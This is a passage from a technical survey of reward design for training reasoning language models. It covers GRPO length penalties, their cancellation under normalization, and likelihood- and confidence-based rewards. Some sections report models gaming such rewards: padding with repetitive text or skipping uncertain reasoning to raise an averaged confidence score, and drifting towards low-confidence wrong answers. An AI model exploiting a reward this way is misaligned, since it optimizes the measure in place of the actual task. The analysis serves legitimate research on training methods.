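and $\lambda$ has disappeared. Four correct responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 at any penalty strength above zero. Lengths of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would give the same four numbers.

These advantages are large. Under correctness alone, a wrong response gets an advantage of −1.34 when about 64% of its group is right. GRPO discourages the correct 4,000-token response just as strongly. With $\lambda = 0$, the same group would have had no effect on training.

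Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this cancellation in *LEAD* and point out that it also happens when every response is wrong, if the penalty covers wrong responses. GRPO then reinforces the shortest wrong response at full strength. If the penalty applies only to correct responses, all the rewards in such a group are zero and GRPO reinforces none of them.

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, does matter in groups that mix correct and wrong responses. Suppose three correct responses have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and a fourth response is wrong. With a correct-only penalty at $\lambda = 0.0001$, the shortest correct response gets an advantage 0.57 higher than the longest. At $\lambda = 0.00001$ the gap is only 0.05. Lowering $\lambda$ weakens the pressure to be brief on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, but not on those it always gets right. As accuracy improves during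 training, more groups become all-correct and the pressure increases, even if $\lambda$ stays fixed.

The derivation assumes division by the group's standard deviation and ignores the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When Wei and colleagues raised the length weight from a quarter of the correctness weight to the same value in runs with ordinary GRPO, the mean response length barely changed, from 1,802 to 1,847 tokens. That fits the cancellation, but it isn't a clean test because those runs also filtered out some groups.

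### Separating correctness from length

LEAD fixes the cancellation by normalizing correctness and length separately within each group, then adding them with weights that sum to 1. When every answer in a group is correct, the correctness part is zero and the length part keeps its weight. Finally, LEAD rescales the sums across the whole batch, which preserves the proportions between questions.

LEAD also makes two changes that the cancellation doesn't require. First, it gives each question its own target length, the mean length of the model's correct responses to that question, and lowers the length reward for responses longer or shorter than the target. Second, it adjusts the reward weights during training, favouring whichever reward still varies and has room to improve. The weight on length starts at 0.5, drops to about 0.08 by step 50 and stays near 0.07.

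Wei and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 51.85% to 53.36%, and mean response length fell from 9,213 to 3,714 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version, length fell by a third, but accuracy dropped from 68.20% to 65.17%.

Most of the shortening in the smaller model probably didn't come from the length reward. Training cut off every response at 4,000 tokens, which by itself penalizes long reasoning. In the paper's run of the same pipeline with zero weight on length, the accuracy and efficiency score imply a mean length of about 3,100 tokens, shorter than LEAD's. That run was less accurate than LEAD, at 50.60%, so the length reward with its two-sided target may have helped mainly by keeping responses from becoming too short.

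The evidence for adaptive weights is also weak. On the accuracy-efficiency score, here with a weight of 10 on accuracy losses, the best fixed weights scored 0.63 and the adaptive version scored 0.68. Three adaptive runs that differed only in training data order scored between 0.62 and 0.72, a range wider than the gap between the two methods.

*Think Dense, Not Long* starts from a different complaint, about how wrong answers affect the correct-only penalty. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct and their average length is $\bar{L}_C$, subtracting the group mean leaves a correct response with

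$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{G}\Big) - \lambda\Big(L_i - \frac{n}{G}\bar{L}_C\Big)$$

before any division. The formula compares the response's length with $\frac{n}{G}\bar{L}_C$, which is less than the average for correct responses. With 2 of 8 responses correct and an average correct length of 4,000 tokens, the baseline is 1,000 tokens. The paper calls this dilution of the length baseline and argues that it penalizes correct responses too much.

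Rearranging the expression helps to show what dilution does:

$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{G}\Big)\big(1-\lambda \bar{L}_C\big) - \lambda\big(L_i - \bar{L}_C\big)$$

The last term compares a correct response with other correct responses, as it should. Dilution affects only the other term, the premium for being correct at all. In the example with $\lambda = 0.0001$, a correct response of average length gets 0.45 instead of 0.75. So dilution weakens the incentive to be correct, but it doesn't increase the difference between long and short correct responses.

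The proposed repair, decoupled conditional advantage, computes a correctness advantage and a length advantage separately:

1. Standardize the length of each correct response against the other correct responses in its group.
2. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, so that a single extreme length can't dominate.
3. Subtract the average of this number over the other correct responses.
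4. Multiply by the share of the group that is correct, $n/G$, which reduces the pressure on hard questions.
5. Subtract the result, times a coefficient $\beta$, from the correctness advantage.

This procedure does not divide by the standard deviation of the reward, so $\beta$ does not cancel out. For the four correct responses of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, $\beta = 0.2$ gives length advantages of about 0.08, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.08, a small fraction of GRPO's 1.34 and 0.45.

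On four mathematics benchmarks, again with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the method averaged 68.5% accuracy with 4,908 tokens. Reinforcement learning without any length term averaged 68.1% with 6,061, so the method used about a fifth fewer tokens without losing accuracy. GRPO with an ordinary linear penalty averaged 64.6% with 4,747 tokens. Its accuracy loss came on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where length fell from the original model's 1,683 tokens to 421 and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, the hardest, length fell by only 16% and accuracy rose slightly. The cancellation would produce this pattern, because the model solves easy questions nearly every time.

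The results give less support to the paper's account of dilution. When the pass-rate factor was kept but length advantages were computed over the whole group, including wrong responses, the model shortened its responses less, to 3,973 tokens on MATH500 instead of 3,248, with nearly the same accuracy. If dilution mainly over-penalized length, shorter responses would be more likely. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9% when the pass-rate factor was removed instead, but that difference is fewer than two of 30 questions.

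A third approach is to limit the coefficient. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, choose for each group the largest $\lambda$ that still leaves every correct response with a non-negative advantage. Their length penalty counts only the tokens beyond an estimated optimal length, and only in correct responses. With $m_i$ for the excess tokens of response $i$ (zero for wrong responses), the limit is

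$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\text{share of wrong responses}}{\max_i m_i - \text{mean}(m)}$$

In the earlier group with correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and one wrong response, an optimal length of 1,000 tokens gives $\lambda_{\max} = 0.0002$. The rewards are then 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the 3,000-token response's reward equals the group mean. The limit is zero when every response is correct, so this rule puts no length pressure on the questions where shortening looks safest, while decoupled conditional advantage puts the most pressure on them. The estimate of the optimal length assumes that response lengths are normally distributed, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is highly idealized.

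### Longer responses without a length term

GRPO's loss can affect length even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues trace this to the factor $1/|y_i|$, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Consider two wrong responses with an advantage of −0.58, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 4,000. Each token of the shorter response gets a weight of −0.00058, and each token of the longer one gets −0.000145. Training penalises each token of the shorter response more, so wrong responses drift longer. The same factor favours shorter responses among correct ones.

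They also criticize the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and the division by response length. Dropping the standard deviation would also prevent $\lambda$ from cancelling. Five popular implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO) had the same length bias because they also divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't include that division.

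In a comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses got longer as reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong responses on the test benchmarks. Dividing by length therefore seems to explain some of the growth, particularly in wrong responses, but not all of it.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* blames negative rewards instead, and its main result concerns PPO. PPO's second network predicts the final reward at every token, and each token's advantage adds up the later changes in that prediction, with weights that shrink by a factor $\kappa$ per token. A common value is $\kappa = 0.95$, at which the final reward has almost no influence on tokens more than 100 positions earlier. Averaging the loss over all $T$ tokens then gives approximately

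$$\text{average loss} \propto -\frac{R}{T(1-\kappa)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the network's last prediction. If $R = -0.5$, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. A longer failure has a smaller loss. If $R$ is positive, a shorter success has a lower (more negative) loss.

The theorem assumes that $\kappa$ is below 1, that the only reward comes at the end, that $R$ has the same sign as the reward, and that the prediction changes by at most some small amount $\delta$ per token. The last condition is demanding because the formula leaves out an error of up to about $\delta/(1-\kappa)$, so the main term is certain to dominate only if $\delta$ is below $|R|/T$, or 0.00005 in the 10,000-token example. The model's behaviour also doesn't follow directly from the loss, because training changes the probabilities of sampled tokens and doesn't directly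 minimize the loss over length.

The paper tests the formula by training a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Loss fell as responses got longer. This agrees with the formula, but longer failed responses would have a smaller loss whatever made them longer.

For GRPO, the paper makes a separate argument about the token that ends a response. If the preceding tokens are held fixed, a negative advantage makes every sampled token less likely, including the ending token, so the model becomes more likely to continue past that point, while a positive advantage likewise makes it more likely to stop there.

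The two papers agree that failures push length up and successes push it down, but they disagree about the cause. *Concise Reasoning* objects that a longer response increases both the number of terms in the sum and the number that divides it, so the total needn't shrink. That is true of the total loss, but Liu and colleagues' argument concerns the weight on each token, which does shrink. The ending-token argument would still apply without the division, so Dr. GRPO wouldn't remove that source of growth. Both effects could be real, and the growth that remained under Dr. GRPO could also have occurred simply because longer reasoning solved more problems.

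The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Liu and colleagues change the loss, while *Concise Reasoning* changes the training problems by adding a short phase of PPO on ones that the model solves at least occasionally. Training on only eight such problems, with no length penalty, cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average response length over four benchmarks from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens and raised its average accuracy from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose only on the multiple-choice science test and fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three mathematics benchmarks.

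GRPO behaved differently on four unsolvable problems. Its advantages were all zero, which left only the term that penalizes drift from the reference model, and responses shrank to under 80 tokens. A length trend during training can thus come from the algorithm, the difficulty of the questions or the drift term, even without a length penalty.

### A target length with an adjusting penalty

Choosing $\lambda$ means putting a price on tokens, which few developers know in advance. They are more likely to know how many tokens they can afford. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, therefore treat length control as a constraint: maximize the expected reward, subject to the average length staying at or below a target $L_t$. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a multiplier to it, which here acts as the penalty strength. After each update of the model, the multiplier changes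 according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\left(\frac{\text{mean length}}{L_t} - 1\right)$$

with $\alpha$ setting the step size and $\lambda$ staying between 0 and 1. If responses are too long on average, the penalty gets stronger. If they are shorter than the target, it relaxes.

LEASH departs from the textbook method in two ways. It penalizes only tokens beyond the target, since otherwise a very short response would earn a bonus. It also clips the reward to the range from −1 to 1. Correct answers start at +1 and wrong ones at −1, so a wrong answer can't fall any further, and LEASH in effect penalizes length only in correct answers. Both changes are sensible, but with them the model no longer optimizes the exact objective from which the multiplier rule is derived. Even the original formulation controls only average length, so individual responses can exceed the target.

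The cancellation applies here too, because LEASH divides by the group's standard deviation. In an all-correct group with at least one response over the target, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the normalized rewards unchanged unless clipping takes effect. Adjusting $\lambda$ therefore matters only in groups that mix correct and incorrect responses, or when it brings $\lambda$ to zero.

Li and colleagues compared the adjusting multiplier with a constant one, averaging over four mathematics benchmarks:

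| Model and target | Original accuracy and tokens | Constant $\lambda$ | Adjusting $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

The version that adjusts the penalty is more accurate and gives shorter responses in every row, but the difference is negligible in the last one. Both versions lost more than 5 points there, so adjusting the penalty didn't help much when the length target was too tight. Each comparison uses only one constant penalty, and a better-tuned constant might have done as well.

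In the 1.5B run, the multiplier peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, with training responses averaging about 2,000 tokens, well under the target. The same model averaged 5,873 tokens on the test benchmarks, so meeting the target on the training questions did not carry over to these harder ones.

### Discounting, and when shortening is free

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a sufficiently weak penalty needn't cost any accuracy. They multiply the correctness reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every token, so a correct response of $L$ tokens earns about $\gamma^L$ and a wrong one earns nothing. When $(1-\gamma)L$ is small, the expected reward is approximately

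$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

which is the correct-only penalty with $\lambda = 1-\gamma$.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero, but a difference in accuracy between two policies stays the same size. The more accurate policy therefore scores higher, and length matters only if they are equally accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a policy which is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1 has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct responses. Responses can be shortened to that point without losing accuracy, but shortening them further reduces it.

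How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy has 80% accuracy with 4,000 tokens and another has 79% with 2,000. The more accurate policy scores higher only if $1-\gamma$ is below about 0.0000063. If the accuracy gap is 0.1 percentage points instead, the limit is about ten times smaller.

The proof that a safe discount exists assumes a response of bounded length, a checker that marks answers right or wrong without error, and a finite set of policies, which guarantees a smallest nonzero gap in accuracy. A language model's parameters vary almost continuously, so there can be a range of policies, each giving slightly shorter and slightly less accurate responses than the last, in which case even a weak discount sacrifices a little accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues restore a finite set by considering only deployed models that always choose their most probable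 token, but training still samples tokens at random. They also derive a value of $\gamma$ that is certain to suffice, but developers can't use it in practice because it depends on the number of possible token sequences, which is about $10^{20{,}480}$ for 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000.

In practice they search for a discount. They apply it only to the reasoning tokens, because discounting the whole response lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point as models dropped formatting tags or zeros from long numbers. Among the discounts that matched undiscounted GRPO's accuracy in training, they keep the one with the shortest responses. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 218 to 170 tokens with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. Phi-4, a larger model, went from 1,060 to 708 tokens on a set of olympiad problems and lost 1.2 points. Because the selection rule favours runs with equal accuracy,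 these results show that responses could be shortened with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that a discount chosen in advance would achieve this.

*Concise Reasoning* is more critical of discounting, since a correct answer at the end of a very long chain of thought may earn too little reward for the model to learn from. At $1-\gamma = 0.001$, for example, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens earns less than 0.01.

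Ayoub and colleagues tested far weaker discounts on Qwen3-1.7B, with $1-\gamma$ between 0.0000001 and 0.0000005. Even the strongest of these reduces the reward for a correct answer by only 0.05% per 1,000 tokens, so the break-even rule predicts almost no effect on any tokens that help. But responses became reliably shorter, and accuracy sometimes fell. The cancellation is a likely reason, because GRPO enlarges even tiny reward differences in all-correct groups. Rewards this close together also make the small constant in the denominator significant, which could explain why the strength of the discount still mattered. If this explanation is right, the shortening in these runs came more from GRPO's normalization than from the discounted objective in the theorem.

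## What the formulas imply for likelihood and confidence rewards

None of the likelihood and confidence rewards has a length term, but several still make responses shorter or longer. The effect on length depends on how the formula combines token probabilities and on whether those tokens come from the model's own response or a fixed reference answer.

### Products and sums favour short responses

Zhao and colleagues point out that sequence probability favours short responses because it is a product of token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.13 and a 500-token response about 0.00004. To match the 100-token response, the 500-token one would need a geometric-mean token probability of about 0.996.

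The logarithm of sequence probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -h\,|y|$$

Here $h$ is the average negative log-probability per token, so the formula is a length penalty with strength $h$. If each token has probability 0.98, $h$ is about 0.02, twenty times the starting value of $\lambda$ in Su and Cardie's method, and the penalty for 50 tokens would cancel the reward for a correct answer. Unlike an ordinary length penalty, this one penalizes less likely tokens more. A token with probability 0.5 adds as much penalty as 34 tokens with probability 0.98.

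The sum and the product rank responses identically but give different GRPO advantages. For four responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98 per token, the sum gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as a length penalty would. The product gives 1.72, −0.38, −0.65 and −0.69, so GRPO reinforces only the shortest. At 2,000 tokens the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the small constant in GRPO's denominator is far larger than any differences between the rewards. A group of such responses gives the model almost no training signal unless one of them is much shorter.

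### Averages can push either way

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this bias but creates another incentive:

| Response | Product | Sum of log-probabilities | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens at 0.98 | 0.13 | −2.0 | −0.020 |
| 500 tokens at 0.98 | 0.000041 | −10.1 | −0.020 |
| 500 tokens at 0.98, then 500 at 0.999 | 0.000025 | −10.6 | −0.011 |

The last response is the second one with 500 nearly certain tokens added, such as a repeated passage. The padding nearly halves the average negative log-probability without improving the original 500 tokens. In general, an extra token raises the average exactly when its own log-probability is above the average so far. (Han and colleagues' self-aligned reward resists this kind of padding, because repeated text scores low on it.)

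Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, write four confidence rewards in one form:

$$r(x,y) = f\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} g(p_t, y_t)\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the next-token distribution and $g$ measures confidence at one position. The four are average log-probability, negative token entropy, self-certainty and probability disparity, which is the gap between the two most likely tokens. The rule for extra tokens applies to all of them, with $g$ in place of log-probability.

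Deleting tokens with below-average confidence also raises the average. Suppose a response has 100 routine tokens with probability 0.995 and 400 reasoning tokens with probability 0.97. Its average log-probability is −0.025. Deleting the reasoning raises that to −0.005. Padding would need about 2,500 extra tokens with probability 0.999 to reach the same average. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *CONFCLIP* that a model is less sure of its reasoning than of the text around it. If so, skipping the reasoning may be an easier way to raise the reward than padding.

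Both outcomes occur in practice. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al.), rewards that average entropy or log-probability led to repetitive padding. In Jin and colleagues' training runs, all four averaged rewards cut responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and the shorter responses were more repetitive. Their starting model already wrote long chains of thought close to the 8,192-token limit, so it had little room for padding and a lot of uncertain reasoning to drop. That may explain the difference, but the formula alone doesn't predict whether a model will learn to pad or shorten its responses.

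An average can also hide uncertainty in the few tokens that determine the answer. If a response has 990 tokens at probability 0.999 and ten at 0.5, its mean log-probability is −0.008, which is higher than that of 1,000 tokens at 0.98, even if the answer depends on those ten. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about self-certainty, whose mean can rise while some tokens remain uncertain.

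### Confidence as a weight on correctness

Zhang and colleagues still check responses against the answer key and use confidence only as a weight. The reward for a correct response is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the reward for a wrong response is minus that number. Confident errors therefore get the lowest reward. The geometric mean also avoids the raw product's bias towards short responses.

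The problem arises because GRPO compares each response's reward with the group mean. Suppose a group has one correct response with confidence 0.9, six wrong ones with confidence 0.9 and one wrong one with confidence 0.5. The mean reward is −0.625, so the less confident wrong response, at −0.5, has a positive advantage and GRPO reinforces it. In one of the paper's runs without a safeguard, the model soon gave only wrong answers, with very low confidence.

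The remedy is to clip confidence to the range from 0.8 to 1. The hesitant response then earns −0.8, below the new mean of −0.66. But the clip is less effective when every response is wrong. In a group with seven wrong responses at 0.9 and one at 0.5, the hesitant one gets an advantage of 2.65 with or without the clip, because of the same cancellation that affects length penalties. The pressure towards hesitant errors stops only once all the wrong responses have a confidence of 0.8 or less.

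### Why reference-answer probability equals expected correctness

When the reward measures the probability of the reference answer, the choice between a sum and an average creates no such incentive, because the model can't change the length of that answer. The chain of thought affects the reward indirectly, by changing the answer's probability.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* derives the VeriFree reward from the ordinary correctness reward. Assume that exactly one string $a^\star$ counts as correct. The model writes a chain of thought $z$ and then samples an answer $a$. For a given $z$, the expected correctness reward is

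$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^\star] = \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$$

since every term except the one for $a^\star$ is zero. Averaging over chains of thought gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[R_{\text{correct}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\big]$$

Both rewards therefore define the same objective, but VeriFree measures it with less noise. If a chain of thought gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3, the correctness reward is 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always returns 0.3. The paper proves that the variance of VeriFree's gradient estimate is no higher than that of the estimate from the correctness reward.

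VeriFree therefore has no more built-in preference about length than the correctness reward does. A chain of 50 tokens and one of 5,000 earn the same reward if they make the right answer equally likely. Normalization could change this, because dividing by the standard deviation would turn reference-answer probabilities that range only from 0.990 to 0.995 into full-sized advantages. Responses would then get shorter if the shorter chains happened to score slightly higher. VeriFree avoids the problem by subtracting the mean reward of the other responses without dividing. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead discards questions on which the rewards vary too little.

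The equivalence does not hold if several strings are correct. Suppose the reference answer is written as 8/5. One chain of thought gives "8/5" a probability of 0.3 and "1.6" a probability of 0.6, so it leads to a correct answer 90% of the time but receives a reward of 0.3. Another gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, so it leads to a correct answer 60% of the time but receives a reward of 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checking, describes this kind of reward as trading the false positives of a model-based checker for the false negatives of exact matching.

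### What the logarithm changes

Kwiatkowski and colleagues favour the logarithm of the same probability. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02. The first rise therefore counts about 35 times as much, although both add 0.01 to the plain probability.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general account of this for a question's overall success rate $p$. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $1/p$, which puts more weight on hard questions. The paper also expands the logarithm as

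$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, $-(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ that is −0.100, close to the full value of −0.105. At $p = 0.01$ it is −0.99 against −4.61.

The reward used by Kwiatkowski and colleagues differs from $\log p$ only in that it takes the logarithm for each chain of thought and then averages, which penalizes confident errors. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces plain probability by less than 0.01 but log-probability by 4.6.

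This can put pressure on length. Suppose a model that answers at once spreads its probability over five plausible answers and gives the right one 0.2. If it reasons first, it gives the right answer 0.99 in 70% of cases, but in the other 30% it commits to a wrong answer and leaves the right one only 0.001. The expected rewards are:

| Behaviour | Plain probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
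| Answer at once | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Reason first | 0.69 | −2.08 |

The log-probability reward favours skipping the reasoning, even though reasoning more than triples the success rate. If the model learned to assign the right answer a probability of 0.01 after a failed chain of thought, reasoning would score −1.39 and again be the better option. This might partly explain why, in the training runs of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the chain of thought on short-answer mathematics first shortened and then recovered under log-probability rewards. They have no complete explanation for this pattern.

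The logarithm also changes how strongly training raises the probability of the reference answer. Because the reward depends on the model's parameters, its gradient has one term that adjusts the chain of thought and another that makes the reference answer more likely after that chain. VeriFree weights the second term by the answer's current probability, while the logarithmic version always gives it a weight of 1. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* gives the example of a chain that ends in "7 apples" when the answer is 6. The logarithmic version still trains the model at full weight to answer 6 after that chain, and the paper suggests that this may reinforce a mismatch between reasoning and answer. If the model learned to ignore its chain of thought, the reward would also give it less incentive to write one.

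### Long reference answers

Plain probability gives almost no training signal on long answers. Suppose the reference is a 200-token proof and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.90. A better chain of thought raises that to 0.92:

| Reward | At 0.90 per token | At 0.92 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0000000007 | 0.00000006 |
| Log-probability | −21.1 | −16.7 |
| Average log-probability | −0.105 | −0.083 |
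| Average probability | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The plain probability rises about 80-fold but remains negligible, so an algorithm that only subtracts a mean makes almost no update. Dividing by the standard deviation would restore the scale, but the response with the largest product would then dominate the group. The problem is much smaller for short answers. Yu and colleagues report that VeriFree's experiments used reference answers of fewer than seven tokens.

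Yu and colleagues chose average probability because the product of token probabilities is too sensitive to single tokens. In their example, raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, with the other two at 0.7 and 0.9, multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.537 to 0.550. This helps if the unlikely token is a synonym for what the model would have written, but is a drawback if the token is the decisive one. An answer with nine routine tokens at 0.99 and a decisive token at 0.01 has an average probability of 0.89, although the model would produce it less than 1% of the time. Average probability therefore no longer equals expected correctness. Still, *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison with human judgements on general questions in which average probability ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, against 69% for a model-based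 checker and 61% for a rule-based one.

### The sharpening theorem

Without a reference answer, training can only build on the probabilities the model already assigns to answers. He et al. prove a version of this for majority-vote rewards. The model answers a question $N$ times, and every response that gives the most common answer gets a reward of 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. The proof considers the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the current policy. That policy multiplies the probability of each majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales everything to sum to 1, so

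$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$, this factor is about 2.72. Suppose the model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On a second question, it gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 25% of the time.

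| Full updates | Majority right: accuracy | Majority wrong: share of majority answer | Majority wrong: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 4% |

The average reward rises on both questions. A real gradient step covers only part of the distance. If it covered a tenth, the majority share would go from 60% to 62% on one question and from 40% to 42% on the other.

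By the theorem, $p$ converges to 1 geometrically, meaning that eventually each update multiplies $1-p$ by at most a constant less than 1. This constant is $e^{-1/\beta}$ if every update reaches its optimum and closer to 1 otherwise. In the limit, the model gives only the majority answer, and the responses that lead to it keep their relative proportions from the starting model.

This assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update covers at least some fixed minimum share of the distance to its optimum. The main text requires only that $p$ keep rising, which isn't enough because a rising sequence can level off below 1. He et al. checked both assumptions on four mathematics problems with 1,024 responses per update. The majority answer stayed the same, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

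The first assumption is less secure with fewer responses, and their usual setting is eight per question. In the example where the wrong answer leads by 40% to 35%, if the other answers are all different, the right answer would win a vote of eight about 36% of the time and tie about 16% of the time, so chance in the early votes could decide which answer takes over.

The theorem also measures drift from the latest policy, which changes with every update, whereas GRPO usually measures it from a fixed copy of the model. With a fixed copy and $\beta = 1$, the majority share in the first example would settle at 80% instead of 100%. The difference matters little at $\beta = 0.005$, the strength that He and colleagues tested, because the share would then settle at practically 100%.

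### From majority votes to confidence

For majority votes, the theorem implies that if responses with the majority answer keep their relative proportions, the mean length converges to the starting model's mean for those responses. He and colleagues don't discuss this implication. Suppose the majority responses average 800 tokens and make up 60% of the total, while the rest average 2,000. The overall mean then falls from 1,280 tokens to 800, although none of the majority responses gets shorter. If the majority responses were the longer ones, the mean would rise.

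He et al. extend the analysis to confidence rewards with what they call a proof sketch, which relies on the claim that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. One full update then multiplies the odds of the more probable response over the less probable one by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. The more probable response gains probability, which keeps its reward higher, and the process repeats. The sketch leaves out self-certainty, which depends only on the token distributions and so can be high for a response that contains improbable tokens, if those tokens were drawn from sharply peaked distributions.

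The claim holds for sequence probability but not for average log-probability, which the sketch is also meant to cover. With sequence probability, the process favours the most probable response, which is often short. With average log-probability, it can favour a longer, less probable one. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a sequence probability of 0.13 and an average log-probability of −0.020. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a sequence probability of 0.007 but a higher average log-probability, −0.010, so the update shifts probability towards it. Average log-probability may still concentrate the model on a few responses, but the sketch doesn't establish whether these are the ones that were initially most probable, or whether they are short or long.

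## How length, confidence and correctness go together in models as they are

A length penalty makes sense if much of a long response is waste, and a confidence reward makes sense if a model is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Researchers can test both assumptions by sampling many responses from a fixed model and checking which are right.

### Why pooled data mislead

Hard questions tend to draw longer responses and more errors. In a sample that mixes questions, long responses can therefore look worse even if the extra length helps. Suppose a model answers one easy and one hard question 100 times each:

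| Question | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Easy | 1,000 | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Hard | 4,000 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Hard | 8,000 | 15 of 50 (30%) |

The longer responses to each question are more accurate than the shorter ones. But when the two questions are combined, 93 of the 100 shortest responses are right, compared with only 25 of the 100 longest. Wrong responses average about 5,400 tokens and right ones about 1,950. A developer who relied on these totals and kept only the shorter kind of response to each question would lower accuracy from 59% to 55%.

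Comparing responses to the same question avoids this problem. It is also the comparison that matters for training, because it is the only one GRPO makes.

Harder questions get longer responses only up to a point. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, sampled ten responses per question from several reasoning models and found that a model gave shorter responses to questions it never solved than to questions it solved in about a fifth of its attempts. They attribute this to overconfidence. Pooling responses across very hard questions could therefore make long responses look better than they are.

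### Length and accuracy within a question

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. They ranked each question's responses by length and computed accuracy separately for the shortest responses, the second shortest, and so on. Each rank includes one response to every question, so differences in question difficulty can't affect the comparison.

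| Model | Benchmark | Mean tokens, correct | Mean tokens, wrong | Most accurate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 667 | 842 | 4th shortest |
| R1-Distill | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 | 2nd shortest |
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | 2nd shortest |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 | shortest |

In three of the four cases, accuracy rose and then fell as responses got longer. The fall is partly due to the 8,000-token limit on responses. A response that hits the limit usually has no answer and is always among the longest for its question. Wrong responses on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many probably hit the limit. The limit matters less for R1-Distill on GSM8K, where responses were much shorter. The most accurate length rank in that case was also the furthest from the shortest.

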